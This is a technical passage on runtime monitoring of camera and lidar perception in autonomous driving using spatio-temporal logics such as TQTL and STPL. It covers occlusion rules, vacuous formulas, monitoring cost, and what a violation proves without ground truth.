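The monitor checks whether the vanished object's last known box overlaps with the box of some other object, id3, taken from either of two frames. The first intersection uses id3's box from the frame before the disappearance, which is enough when a cyclist gradually passes behind a parked van. The second uses id3's box from the frame after the disappearance.

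The second intersection is needed when the object in front moves quickly. Suppose a cyclist's box runs from pixel 600 to 680 and an overtaking van's box, at about the same height, runs from 300 to 590, so the two do not overlap. In the next frame the van's box runs from 380 to 670 and the cyclist has vanished. The van's box now overlaps the cyclist's previous box, so the formula holds. Without the second intersection, the monitor would raise a false alarm.

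Hekmatnejad and colleagues also write a version without regions, in which the two box centres must be closer than a fixed distance. They consider it less realistic. No single distance limit suits objects of every size. A van 400 pixels wide can hide a cyclist whose centre is 180 pixels from its own, while two pedestrians whose centres are 60 pixels apart may not overlap at all.

The version with regions is still easy to satisfy, since a single shared pixel is enough. An engineer could use the area operator to require the other object to cover at least half of the vanished object's box. A harder problem is that overlapping boxes in an image don't show which object is in front. If a detector loses a cyclist riding in front of a parked car, the overlap with the car's box satisfies the formula, and the monitor misses the error.

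Duplicate detections can have the same effect. In frame 5, the rider's pedestrian box lies entirely within the cyclist box. If the detector had been confident about the cyclist and then lost that detection in the next frame, the formula would have treated the rider as an object that might be hiding the cyclist.

False alarms also remain possible, because the monitor can recognize an occlusion only if the object in front is in the object stream. The detector in the KITTI example reports only cars, cyclists and pedestrians, so if a pedestrian walked behind a tree or a wall, the monitor would flag the disappearance as an error.

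Occlusion also matters when objects appear. Balakrishnan and colleagues' rule requires that a confidently detected object already existed in the previous frame, with an exception for the image border but none for occlusion. In one of their simulated scenarios, a partly hidden pedestrian suddenly crosses the road. If the detector first reports such a person with high confidence as they step into the open, the detection violates the rule even though the detector has done well. An engineer could add the "covered" condition here too, using the previous frame instead of the next, so that a new object may emerge from behind another.

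### Requirements for lidar

Lidar measures distance, so it can help determine which object is in front. Hekmatnejad and colleagues wrote two lidar requirements for scenes from nuScenes. They place the origin at the ego car, which carries the sensors, and ignore height, so each three-dimensional box becomes a rectangle on the ground.

One requirement is that a car driving toward the ego car must also have existed in the previous frame. In an example with two consecutive frames, a car is visible in the first camera image, but no lidar points fall on it and the lidar annotation omits it. In the second frame, a few points fall on the car, and it has the label "car".

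The formula applies when a car is close to a region labelled as drivable, meaning that the car's centre lies between the region's left and right edges and its distance ahead is within set multiples of the region's distance. The formula then requires the previous frame to contain a car with the same identifier, further from the ego car than it is now. A car that the sensors missed in one frame and detected in the next violates this requirement, so the monitor detects the miss one frame late, without human labels.

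Every approaching car has a first frame in which it appears, even if the perception system works perfectly, so the limits on position have to exclude the places where cars normally come into range. A car that pulls out from behind a truck would still violate the rule, because the rule has no exception for occlusion.

The other requirement does have one. It covers cars travelling in the same direction as each other, one to six metres to the left of the ego car. A detected car there must have lidar points inside its box unless another car hides it. To test whether one car hides another, the formula uses the angle between them from the ego car's viewpoint. Once the angle closes, the hidden car's box must contain no points until the angle opens again. In a four-frame example, one car hides another in the second and third frames, and the hidden car's box is empty in both.

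This formula applies only if both cars have lidar points in their boxes at the start, so a car in plain view whose box contains no points would not violate it. A simpler formula could cover that case by requiring every box to contain at least one point, but it would raise an alarm for every hidden car that the system correctly remembers.

### What the spatial logics leave out

Like TQTL, STPL assumes that each object has a unique identifier. Hekmatnejad and colleagues write that relaxing this assumption would require probabilistic reasoning, which they leave out of scope. They suggest using the relative positions of objects to detect wrong identifiers, as the overlap check on object 3 does. But a formula cannot express that two detections are the same pedestrian with 80% probability, or give less weight to a violation that depends on a doubtful match.

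Each object also has only one class and one confidence, so if a detector assigns 0.45 to "cyclist" and 0.40 to "pedestrian", the monitor reads only "cyclist". Hekmatnejad and colleagues outline an extension that allows an object to have several classes, but it would need a new quantifier over classes.

*Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes several other temporal logics that represent uncertainty for robots with noisy perception. Some formulas refer to the probability of a robot's position relative to landmarks on its map, and Gaussian Distribution Temporal Logic can express requirements directly about probability distributions. Researchers developed these logics mainly for planning a robot's own movements. Applying them to a street scene would also require the probability that each detection belongs to a particular person.

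Both spatial logics give only a yes or no, whereas TQTL gives a robustness number. Overlap seems to have a natural margin that a monitor could report, such as the difference between the 93% of its area that object 1's box keeps and the 30% the rule requires. A margin for "nonempty" is harder to define, because an empty intersection has zero area however far apart the two boxes are. Hekmatnejad and colleagues leave a robustness measure for STPL to future work.

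A box is also a crude outline. The box around a cyclist contains a lot of road and background, so two boxes can overlap when the objects in the image do not. Balakrishnan and colleagues hope to add rotated shapes and the pixel-by-pixel outlines that segmentation networks produce. The formulas would still depend on the perception system's output. *Pretrained Embeddings as a Behavior Specification Mechanism* (2025) notes that most such logics rely on labels, confidences and track identifiers, and proposes formulas about a network's learned features instead.

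*Guiding Neuro-Symbolic Scenario Generation with Spatio-Temporal Logic* (2026) instead represents occlusion explicitly. Its logic treats road users as nodes in a graph that changes over time, and a link between two nodes can mean that one sees the other. In its example, a motorcyclist has a link to the crossroads but none to a pedestrian behind the car in front. This avoids the ambiguity of overlapping boxes, and it suits generated traffic scenes, where the positions of all road users are known. A monitor on the road would have to infer the links from its own sensors, and it cannot include a pedestrian whom no sensor has detected.

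The closest recent extension of the region-based approach is a search language for driving recordings, to which Anderson and colleagues added object quantifiers in 2026. Like STPL, it uses the spatial logic S4u. With the quantifiers, a user can search for the same pedestrian overlapping a car or bus for five frames in a row, or for pairs of frames in which every car in the first is still present in the second. The language still takes each object's identity from the data, and Anderson and colleagues ran it on hand-labelled recordings, where identities are far more reliable than those from a tracker.

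## Formulas that are satisfied for the wrong reason

A trace satisfies a formula vacuously if the formula is true but part of it made no difference to the result. The usual cause is an "if … then" rule whose "if" part never comes true. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2016) gives the example "whenever a request arrives, an acknowledgement eventually follows". A system that never receives a request satisfies this formula, even if it would ignore one.

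*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) cites a more general definition of vacuity by Beer and colleagues, in which a true formula is vacuous in one of its parts if it would stay true whatever formula replaced that part.

### Rules that never apply

Two of the STPL formulas that Hekmatnejad and colleagues checked on the six KITTI frames hold vacuously. One requires that any object classified as a pedestrian with a confidence over 0.8 keep that class with a confidence over 0.7 for the next second, in a box that overlaps no other. They note that the frames satisfy it because no pedestrian has a confidence over 0.8.

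Lowering the threshold to 0.79 would reverse the result. The rule would then apply to object 2, which is classified as a pedestrian with a confidence of exactly 0.80 in frame 4. It would fail in frame 5, where object 2 is classified as a cyclist with a confidence of 0.62.

The other formula is the rule that an object detected with high confidence may vanish only behind another object. It holds because every object is near the image border, where the rule makes an exception. It would hold even without that exception, because no high-confidence object vanishes. Only the car's confidence ever exceeds 0.8, and the car is present in all six frames. The result therefore provides no evidence of how the detector handles occlusion.

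*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) describes a test for this problem in controllers that learn by trial and error. The test makes the required outcome impossible and checks whether the formula still holds. Replacing everything after "then" in the pedestrian rule with "false" turns the rule into "no pedestrian ever has a confidence over 0.8". The six frames also satisfy this version, so the part after "then" had no effect on the result. Bacchiani also computes a vacuity score, which is the share of successful runs in which the tested part had no effect.

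A runtime monitor could provide similar information by counting how often each trigger comes true and reporting the count with the verdict. A low count does not necessarily mean the rule is badly written, since a rule about emergencies should rarely apply.

### An overlap formula that ignores the jump

Both the preprint and the published version of Balakrishnan and colleagues' paper express their 30% overlap requirement with this formula, here in simplified notation:

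∀id1@x, previous ∃id2@y, (id2 = id1 implies overlap)

The formula requires the previous frame to contain some object such that, if it has the same identifier as the current object, their boxes overlap. But "p implies q" is true whenever p is false, so any object in the previous frame with a different identifier satisfies the condition.

In the example of the renumbered pedestrian, object 3's boxes in frames 0 and 1 do not overlap. But the formula is satisfied if any one object from frame 0 meets its condition, and the car meets it. The car's identifier is 1, not 3, so "if the car is object 3, the boxes overlap" is true, and the monitor raises no alarm.

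The formula can fail only if the previous frame was empty or its only object was the same one with too little overlap. A street with two or more detected objects therefore satisfies it however badly the tracker performs, and the first car to enter an empty view violates it. Balakrishnan and colleagues used the formula to time their tool and did not report any violations, so the mistake probably has little effect on their results.

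It is an easy mistake to make. Hekmatnejad and colleagues include the same combination of "some object" and "implies" in a template for rules that follow an identity, although their own overlap requirement for cars avoids it. In a survey by Dokhanchi and colleagues, a user with a background in formal logic made the equivalent mistake with "eventually". The requirement was that at some time in the first 30 seconds, the speed goes over 100 and stays there for 20 seconds. The user wrote:

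eventually, within 30 seconds, (speed over 100 implies speed stays over 100 for 20 seconds)

No car can violate this formula. If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the implication is true at that moment. Otherwise, the speed is over 100 for the whole 30 seconds, and the implication is true at the start.

"Some" normally goes with "and", and "every" with "implies". This gives two ways to repair the overlap formula:

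- **Same identity and overlap:** ∀id1@x, previous ∃id2@y, (id2 = id1 and overlap)
- **Every object with the same identity overlaps:** ∀id1@x, previous ∀id2@y, (id2 = id1 implies overlap)

| Event | Original formula | "Some … and" | "Every … implies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object 3 jumps between frames 0 and 1 | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Object 5 first appears in frame 3 | No alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
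| Object 3 is missing from frame 4 | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |

Neither repair detects the disappearance, because both start from the objects in the current frame and compare them with the previous one. An engineer can check for it by replacing "previous" with "next". The "some … and" version then raises an alarm when object 3 disappears, because no object in frame 4 has its identifier. The "every … implies" version still raises no alarm, because it has no box to compare and so holds vacuously. Raising no alarm is correct if a van is hiding the object, but it misses an error if the detector has lost it.

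It seems better to use "every … implies" for jumps and a separate rule for disappearances, with exceptions for borders and occlusion. The engineer can then tell from the alarm whether an object jumped or disappeared.

### Missing objects and the ends of a recording

In STPL, any comparison that reads an attribute of an absent object is false. Object 4 is absent from frame 1, so "its confidence is over 0.5" is false there, and so is "its confidence is 0.5 or less". As a result, two formulas that look equivalent can give different verdicts:

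- next P(id) > 0.5
- next not (P(id) ≤ 0.5)

The two formulas agree on every object that is still present in the next frame. If the object is gone, the first is false and the second is true. Balakrishnan and colleagues' definitions for STQL do not cover absent objects, so whoever programs the monitor must choose between the two.

The first and last frames need a similar convention, because one has no previous frame and the other has no next frame.

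| Operator | Value where the neighbouring frame does not exist |
|---|---|
| next p | False in the last frame |
| weak next p | True in the last frame |
| previous p | False in the first frame |
| weak previous p | True in the first frame |

For a monitor in a car, the first frame matters more than the last because every restart produces a new first frame. Balakrishnan and colleagues do not define "previous" for the first frame. Their rule requires any object detected with high confidence away from the border to have existed in the previous frame. If "previous" evaluates to false at the first frame, the rule will raise an alarm for each such object at every start.

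Hekmatnejad and colleagues use the weak version to find new objects, meaning objects whose identifiers did not appear in the previous frame. All four objects in frame 0 count as new under this definition.

Weak "next" can also cause false alarms if it appears in a trigger. The rule about vanishing objects applies when an object is "next gone". With ordinary "next", that condition is false in the last frame and the rule does not apply, but weak "next" would count every object in that frame as gone. If the border exception covered only the outer 50 pixels, the rule would then apply to the car in frame 5, which has a confidence of 0.92 and a left edge at pixel 52. No other box overlaps the car's, so the monitor would report an error only because the recording had ended.

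### Choosing the thresholds

Under the rule that a confident object must already have existed, an object with a confidence over 0.8 must have had a confidence over 0.7 in the previous frame. The table shows what happens on frames 1 to 5 when both thresholds are lowered. It leaves out the border exception.

| Threshold now / in the previous frame | Detections checked | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.7 | 5 | None |
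| 0.7 / 0.6 | 8 | Object 5 in frame 3, object 2 in frame 4 |
| 0.6 / 0.5 | 13 | Object 5 in frame 3, object 3 in frame 5 |

At the original setting, all five detections the rule applies to are of the car, so the rule does not test detections of the cyclist or the pedestrians. Lowering the first threshold applies the rule to more detections and can add alarms, while lowering the second can only remove alarms. Object 2 had a confidence of 0.59 in frame 3, which is too low for the middle setting but high enough for the last one.

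The two alarms at the last setting probably come from mixed-up object identifiers. Object 5 seems to be a pedestrian who was object 3 one frame earlier, and object 3 in frame 5 is the rider, whose box was labeled object 2 in frame 4. Whether these are false alarms depends on whether the monitor is meant to check only the detector or the tracker as well.

The border exception mainly helps with objects entering the view, because the rule looks back in time, although Balakrishnan and colleagues describe it as a filter for objects leaving. If the margin is too narrow, ordinary arrivals cause false alarms, but a wide margin hides errors at the sides of the image, where a pedestrian about to cross may first appear. A wide margin can also exclude the nearest road users, whose large boxes often reach the bottom of the image.

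The six frames show both kinds of mistake for the overlap threshold. Suppose the new box must cover a minimum share of the old one. At 30%, the monitor raises two alarms, both for object 3's jumps across the image. It misses an error in frame 4, where object 2's identifier seems to pass from the cyclist's box to the rider's smaller one, which covers only 43% of the old box. At 50%, the monitor catches this error too. At 70%, it also raises a false alarm in frame 2, where a correctly tracked pedestrian's new box covers 64% of the old one.

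A 50% threshold fits these frames best, but six frames are far too few to choose a threshold for a car. An engineer would need labelled recordings with a realistic mix of speeds, distances and crowds, and would have to decide how many false alarms to accept for each additional error detected.

### Where the requirements come from

Engineers usually start with a sentence in ordinary language, which may be ambiguous. *Enhancing Transformation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic Using LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a robot that detects an obstacle within 1 metre and must then move away and stay at least 1.5 metres from it "for at least 30 consecutive seconds within the next 50 seconds". The robot has 20 seconds to get clear if the whole 30-second period must fit within the 50 seconds, but 50 seconds if only the start of that period must.

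Restricting the language can reduce such ambiguity. FRET, an open-source tool from NASA Ames, has engineers fill in fixed fields, such as the condition, the component, the timing and the required response. *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) describes how FRET translates these entries into metric temporal logic, as part of a process for producing monitors for robots. FRET also has a simulator that helps engineers check what a requirement means.

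*Plenty to FRET About* (2026) uses FRET to write requirements for a robot that helps people dress, and derives them from a hazard analysis. This ties each rule to a hazard, unlike a list of plausible sanity checks. But FRET does not support first-order temporal logic, according to *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025), so it has no object quantifiers for expressing a rule about every cyclist in a frame.

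PyFoReL, a Python-like language for STPL, lets engineers build a requirement from reusable parts and ensures that the result is a valid STPL formula. That check would not prevent the overlap mistake, because a formula of the form "some object … implies" is valid STPL.

Dokhanchi and colleagues developed automatic checks for formulas that are always true, always false, redundant or vacuous. These checks would catch the speed formula but not the overlap formula, because they cover a logic without object quantifiers and because the overlap formula can fail when the previous frame is empty.

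Another approach is to learn formulas from recorded behaviour. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) cites several methods that do this for signal temporal logic, some using neural networks. For perception, however, a recording shows what the detector usually does, including its recurring mistakes. "No pedestrian has a confidence over 0.8" holds in all six frames, but it would be a bad requirement.

Language models can translate English into temporal logic, but in recent tests they often got the meaning wrong. *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, May 2026) tested several models on translating engineering requirements into signal temporal logic. Human judges accepted 53% of the translations from English by Claude Opus 4.7, 50% of those by DeepSeek-V4, and 53% of those by a much smaller model the researchers trained for the task. Stronger general models have appeared since.

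Syntactically valid formulas often have the wrong meaning. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) presents a system whose formulas were syntactically valid in 93.7% of cases but matched the intended meaning in only 27.8%. Automatic checks that a formula was valid, satisfiable and non-trivial passed 86.2% of the output, so at least two thirds of the formulas that passed were wrong. *LTLGuard* (2026) reports a similar gap for small models. Its method raised Mistral-7B's share of valid formulas from 10% to 92.8%, but no configuration matched the intended meaning in more than 40% of cases.

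High scores on older benchmarks can also be misleading. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) reports near-perfect results on them, but notes that they don't test whether a system can connect the formula's basic statements to a new environment. For a perception monitor, this would include working out which class labels count as "a cyclist".

These studies cover linear and signal temporal logic, which have no object quantifiers, so they do not show how well models would write STPL. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest connecting language models to PyFoReL, but expect to need debugging tools because the translations cannot always be trusted. A simple check is to run each new formula on a few short traces it should reject. For the overlap formula, a two-frame trace would have been enough, with one object that stays still and another that jumps across the image.

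## The cost of checking object formulas frame by frame

A camera that takes 25 frames per second delivers one every 40 milliseconds, and a monitor that needs longer than that to check each frame falls further and further behind. This is rarely a problem for ordinary signals. *MSTLO* (Thomsen, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for signal temporal logic that took about 0.29 microseconds per sample on a laptop, for a formula with a window of 100 samples nested inside one of 1,000. For "always", the monitor only has to track the smallest value in the window as samples enter and leave, so a longer window does not slow it down.

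Object formulas take more computation because the monitor has to check many combinations of objects and, if the formula uses a freeze quantifier, many combinations of frames.

### Combinations of objects

A formula with three object variables can refer to any three objects in the scene. With five objects per frame, there are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 ways to assign objects to variables, and with 24 objects there are 13,824. The monitor may need a separate truth value for each assignment.

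Hekmatnejad and colleagues measured this growth with their rule that a confident object may vanish only behind another, which has three nested object variables. They ran it on artificial recordings of 25 frames:

| Most objects in any frame | Computing time |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.06 s |
| 10 | 0.44 s |
| 20 | 2.42 s |
| 40 | 20.03 s |

In theory, doubling the number of objects makes a formula with three variables take eight times as long to check. The measured factors were between 5.5 and 8.3. The assignments of objects to variables don't depend on each other, so a computer with many cores could check them in parallel.

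### Combinations of frames

Most signal formulas compare each sample with a constant, so the monitor can compute the result once and reuse it. A comparison with a frozen frame, such as "this object's confidence is at most a tenth lower than in frame x", is harder to reuse because the result can differ for every x. The monitor therefore has to keep the old frames and repeat the comparison.

If a formula uses several frozen values at once, a simple algorithm has to try every combination of them. Ghorbel and Prabhu (2024) note in *Fast and Scalable Monitoring for Value-Freeze Operator augmented Signal Temporal Logic* that the algorithm's running time grows at least as fast as the trace length raised to the number of frozen variables plus one. For a trace of 200 frames, that means 40,000 steps with one frozen variable, 8 million with two and 1.6 billion with three.

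Monitoring STPL is PSPACE-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for such problems. STPL inherits this difficulty from Timed Propositional Temporal Logic, the source of its freeze quantifier. The difficulty depends on letting formulas use any number of frozen variables together. According to *An Efficient Algorithm for Monitoring Practical TPTL Specifications*, monitoring takes only polynomial time if that number has a fixed limit.

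Hekmatnejad and colleagues restrict how the variables interact instead of limiting their number. In their fragment, a formula may not use a time or object variable inside the scope of another freeze quantifier. One of these two similar formulas satisfies the restriction:

- **Inside the fragment:** x. always (more than 2 frames have passed since x, and y. eventually (less than 0.01 seconds have passed since y))
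- **Outside the fragment:** x. always y. eventually (more than 2 frames have passed since x, and less than 0.01 seconds have passed since y)

The formula outside the fragment still refers to x after the monitor has stored y, so the monitor needs both values at once.

Some formulas break the restriction only because of how the engineer wrote them. The repaired overlap rule, "∀id1@x, previous ∀id2@y, (id2 = id1 implies overlap)", stores a second frame in y and then uses id1. But the monitor reads id2's box in the same frame in which it selects id2, so the engineer can delete "@y". Other formulas need two frozen frames, such as one that compares an object's confidence with the confidence of one object in frame x and of another in frame y.

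### Working backward through a recording

The STPL tool checks finished recordings using dynamic programming. It breaks the formula into small parts, stores the result for each part and builds the larger results from them.

The tool starts at the last frame because temporal operators refer to the future. "Always p" is true in a frame if p is true there and "always p" is true in the next frame. "P until q" is true if q is true now, or if p is true now and "p until q" is true in the next frame. So at each step back, the tool needs only the results for the current frame and the one after it.

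For a freeze quantifier, the tool sets x to one frame at a time and works backward from the end of the recording to that frame. This is the pass for object 2 in the six KITTI frames, with x set to frame 0, where the object is a cyclist:

| Frame | Class | Same class as in frame 0? | Same class from here to the end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Cyclist | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Pedestrian | No | No |
| 3 | Cyclist | Yes | No |
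| 2 | Pedestrian | No | No |
| 1 | Cyclist | Yes | No |
| 0 | Cyclist | Yes | No |

The tool stores the "no" from the last row as the result for frame 0, then repeats the pass with x set to each of frames 1 to 5 in turn. Only frame 5 gets a "yes". The frozen part of the formula now has one truth value per frame, like any ordinary statement, so a final backward pass can evaluate the outer "always", which is false.

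If a formula has several frozen parts, the tool begins with the innermost. This works only if the inner part's result doesn't depend on the frame stored by an outer quantifier, so the fragment forbids inner parts from referring to that frame.

The six passes take 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21 steps. A recording twice as long takes roughly four times as many steps. In tests of the 2016 algorithm that the STPL tool builds on, checking one formula took 0.077 seconds for 1,000 samples, 0.33 seconds for 2,000 and 8.5 seconds for 10,000.

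### The STPL bound

For formulas in the fragment, Hekmatnejad and colleagues give this upper bound on the running time, up to a constant factor:

(objects)^(object variables) × frozen variables × formula size × frames² × K × c

| Factor | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Objects | The largest number of objects in any frame |
| Object variables | The largest number of object variables in use within one quantifier's scope |
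| Frozen variables | The number of freeze quantifiers' time variables, or 1 if there are none |
| Formula size | The number of parts in the formula |
| Frames | The length of the recording |
| K | The cost of one operation on regions, such as an intersection |
| c | The largest number of frames that a time limit in the formula covers |

The memory bound leaves out the number of frozen variables and c, and grows with the number of frames instead of its square.

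On real driving data with up to 24 objects per frame, checking a formula with two object variables and one frozen frame took 0.13 seconds for 25 frames and 11.3 seconds for 200. At 25 frames per second, 200 frames last eight seconds, so this tool could not have kept up with the camera.

Rewriting a formula can save far more time than using a faster computer. Hekmatnejad and colleagues timed two versions of the requirement that boxes never move or change size. The first stores a frame and compares each old box with the new one, and it took 63.5 seconds for 200 frames. The second uses the spatial "always" and "eventually" with only one object variable and no frozen frame, and it took 0.18 seconds.

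A programmer could also check some rules with much less computation by writing a program for each rule. To check that objects keep their class, a program only has to remember the first class of each identifier and compare it with the class in every new frame. With five objects, that is five comparisons per frame. The general algorithm takes more computation, but it lets the programmer change the rule without writing a new program.

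Ghorbel and Prabhu found a faster offline method for signals. Their algorithm stores the intervals in which each part of the formula is true, instead of a value for every sample, and reuses work from one frozen value to the next. For most real signals, the running time grows slightly faster than the length of the trace, and traces of 100,000 samples took less than two minutes. The method relies on truth values changing rarely, so a flickering detector would probably reduce the benefit. It also doesn't support object quantifiers.

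### Storing regions as boxes or grids

K and c cover the spatial part of a formula, and the cost of that part depends heavily on how the tool stores regions. A simple method is to store each region as a list of rectangles. The intersection of two rectangles is at most one rectangle, but their union can require both. If one region consists of 10 rectangles and another of 20, their union can require 30 rectangles and their intersection 200.

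Spatial "until" combines unions and intersections at every frame, so the lists can grow very quickly when an engineer nests it. Hekmatnejad and colleagues calculated the largest possible number of rectangles when each operator has another "until" on both sides:

| Frames processed | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 15 | 135 |
| 4 | 4 | 64 | 8,704 |
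| 5 | 5 | 325 | 2,829,125 |

A quadtree avoids this explosion. It divides the image into four quarters and keeps dividing any quarter that the region only partly covers, down to a fixed resolution. However complicated the region becomes, the tree can't have more cells than that resolution allows, so K bounds the computation each operation needs, although K can be large. For three-dimensional regions, an octree does the same with eight parts.

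These are worst cases, and most practical rules stay far below them. The rule about vanishing objects combines two intersections of boxes, so for any choice of objects it needs at most two rectangles. Nested spatial "always" also takes little computation because intersecting boxes never leaves more than one box. The STPL tool merges fragments after each operation to keep its lists short.

### Monitoring with a limited buffer

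A monitor in a car has to check formulas during the drive. PerceMon, the online tool from Balakrishnan and colleagues, keeps recent frames in a buffer and drops the oldest when a new one arrives. The size of the buffer depends on the formula's history (how many past frames it needs) and horizon (how many future frames it needs). The memory and the work per frame therefore don't grow with the length of the drive.

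A longer horizon delays the verdict. At 25 frames per second, if a formula looks one second ahead, PerceMon evaluates it 25 frames late. Formulas about the past avoid this delay but need a longer history.

PerceMon also can't check a rule with no limit on either side, such as "an object keeps its class in all later frames". An engineer could require each object to have the same class as in the previous frame, which would catch object 2's relabelling in frame 2 of the KITTI sequence. But it would miss object 4's change from pedestrian to car, because the object is absent for two frames in between. Catching that change requires looking back three frames. An object can stay hidden for longer than any buffer covers and return with a different class.

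Hekmatnejad and colleagues point out that online monitoring of past-time formulas has the same theoretical complexity as their offline algorithm. They consider it practical for rules that cover a short, bounded period.

### PerceMon in the CARLA simulator

Balakrishnan and colleagues connected PerceMon to the driving simulator CARLA through ROS, software that passes messages between the parts of a robot. The neural network YOLO detected objects in the simulated camera images, and a SORT tracker followed them from frame to frame.

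They chose scenes in which perception often fails, including one with a cyclist crossing a poorly lit road after sunset, and added other vehicles to vary the number of objects. PerceMon checked the rule that a confident object must already have existed and the rule that an object's boxes must overlap between frames. The average computing times per frame were:

| Average number of objects | Existence rule | Overlap rule |
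|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0070 ms | 0.0073 ms |
| 5 | 0.014 ms | 0.023 ms |
| 10 | 0.54 ms | 0.63 ms |

Even with ten objects, checking each rule took less than 2% of the 40 milliseconds between frames. The times don't include the detector and tracker, and an average can hide occasional slow frames, which matter in a system that has to react on time.

PerceMon's speed on a busy street is hard to predict from these figures. Both rules have two object variables, so doubling the number of objects should roughly quadruple the checking time. But from five to ten objects, the overlap rule became 27 times slower and the existence rule 39 times slower. Balakrishnan and colleagues don't explain the jump. If the overlap rule's time quadrupled with each further doubling, checking 40 objects would take about 10 milliseconds. If it kept growing 27-fold, the check would take almost half a second, which is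 far too long for a live monitor.

The experiment measured only computing time. Balakrishnan and colleagues do not report how many errors YOLO and the tracker made in these scenes or how many of those errors the monitor caught.

### Newer and faster tools

No faster online monitor for TQTL, STQL or STPL seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. PerceMon is still available, and Balakrishnan and colleagues' Python package has versions for Python 3.14, which came out in October 2025.

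The search language for driving recordings uses less computation by turning each query into a finite automaton, a simple machine that moves from one state to another as it reads the frames. According to Hekmatnejad and colleagues, the original version left out object quantifiers so that it could run in real time. Anderson and colleagues used their version with quantifiers to generate training examples for a language model, a task with no 40-millisecond deadline. For very large datasets, Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest using the search language to find interesting stretches quickly, then checking only those with STPL.

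Fast signal monitors could check rules that concern one object at a time and use only fixed thresholds, with a separate monitor for each object identifier. Thomsen and colleagues measured 0.29 microseconds per sample for a monitor that waits until the time window has passed, so 40 such monitors would need about 12 microseconds per frame. A version that reports the range of robustness values still possible before the window ends took 469 microseconds per sample on the same formula, or about 19 milliseconds per frame for 40 objects. Rules that compare different objects, such as those about occlusion, would still need a logic with object quantifiers.

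## What an inconsistency proves when the true scene is unknown

A monitor can compute that an object stream violates a formula, but it has no ground truth to compare the stream with. To conclude that the perception system made an error, an engineer needs a further premise:

1. The object stream violates the formula.
2. Every correct stream would satisfy the formula.
3. Therefore, at least one output in the stream is wrong.

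The monitor determines whether the stream violates the formula. The premise about correct streams is a claim about streets, cameras and road users, and the engineer who writes the formula has to make sure it is true.

That premise is easiest to defend if nothing in the scene can change. For *Why is the video analytics accuracy fluctuating* (2022), researchers filmed motionless 3D models under a flicker-free light and took the frames directly from the camera to avoid video compression. The number of objects was the same in every frame, yet the detectors' counts varied, so some counts must have been wrong. For one face detector, the number of correctly detected faces fluctuated by up to 21.7%.

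### Correct streams that violate a formula

On a road, a correct stream can violate a plausible rule:

| Event | Correct output | Rule it violates | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person steps behind a van | The person disappears | Objects do not vanish in mid-view | Make an exception for occlusion |
| A cyclist dismounts | "Cyclist" becomes "pedestrian" | Objects keep their class | Forbid only a change and a change back within a second |
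| The system drops a frame | Objects move twice as far between frames | Boxes overlap from frame to frame | Apply the rule only if the frames are close in time |
| A cyclist crosses quickly at a low frame rate | The boxes do not overlap | Boxes overlap from frame to frame | Limit the speed instead of requiring overlap |

In the van example, the correct output depends on the system's task. If the system should report only visible objects, the person should disappear from its output. If the planner relies on the system to keep tracking people who are briefly hidden, the disappearance is an error. Hekmatnejad and colleagues similarly ask whether a camera network should classify everything within the lidar's range or only objects above a certain size in pixels.

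The repair for the dismounting cyclist resembles a check in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020). The paper's consistency checks are short Python functions, and the one for heart recordings raises an alarm only if the diagnosis changes and then changes back within 30 seconds. A similar rule with a one-second limit would accept a dismount. It would still catch object 2 in the KITTI sequence, because a person can't get off a bicycle and back on in 0.08 seconds.

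A formula can also allow for late frames. Hekmatnejad and colleagues require a new object to be present in both of the next two frames, but only if those frames arrive within a second. The time limit doesn't help if the software replaces a lost frame with an empty one, because the timestamps look normal and every object seems to vanish. The stream then contains a wrong output that the detector didn't produce.

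Suppose the fast cyclist's bicycle is 1.8 m long and crosses in front of a stationary camera at 6 m/s. At 25 frames per second it moves 0.24 m between frames, so the new box covers 87% of the old one. At two frames per second it moves 3 m and the boxes don't overlap. A perfect detector would violate the 30% overlap rule at any rate below about 4.8 frames per second. Kang and colleagues did not test their flicker check on nuScenes because that dataset has only two labelled frames per second.

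Exceptions rarely cover every case, so a violation is usually strong evidence of an error but seldom proof. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) models both situations. In its weakest deterministic model, a test always passes if everything it checks is working, which restates the premise about correct streams. Its "Noisy-OR" model drops this guarantee and gives each possible fault its own false-alarm probability. If each of two detectors has a 0.05% chance of causing a false alarm when they are compared, the chance that the comparison fails when both are right is 0.0005 + 0.0005 − 0.0005², or just under 0.1%.

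### Four sources of redundancy

A consistency check needs two pieces of information about the same thing. They can come from four places:

| Source | Errors it can expose | Why correct outputs may still disagree |
|---|---|---|
| The same output over time | Flicker, jumps, changes of class | The scene changed |
| Different sensors | Objects that one sensor missed or invented | The sensors cover different areas |
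| Different modules | Objects lost or altered between modules | One module corrected another's mistake |
| Knowledge of the world | Impossible speeds, sizes or places | The map is out of date, or people behave unexpectedly |

Comparing an output with earlier outputs needs no extra hardware, and most of the TQTL and STPL rules do this. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes a method that also uses a second camera. It transfers each detected object from one camera's view to the other's, and reports a suspected missed detection if the object is absent from the other view or from later frames.

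Kang and colleagues project lidar boxes onto the camera image and look for matching camera boxes. Their example code counts lidar boxes that overlap no camera box, but it doesn't count camera boxes without a lidar match. It can therefore expose a pedestrian the camera network missed, but not one the lidar network missed. An engineer would need to run the comparison in both directions to catch both kinds of miss.

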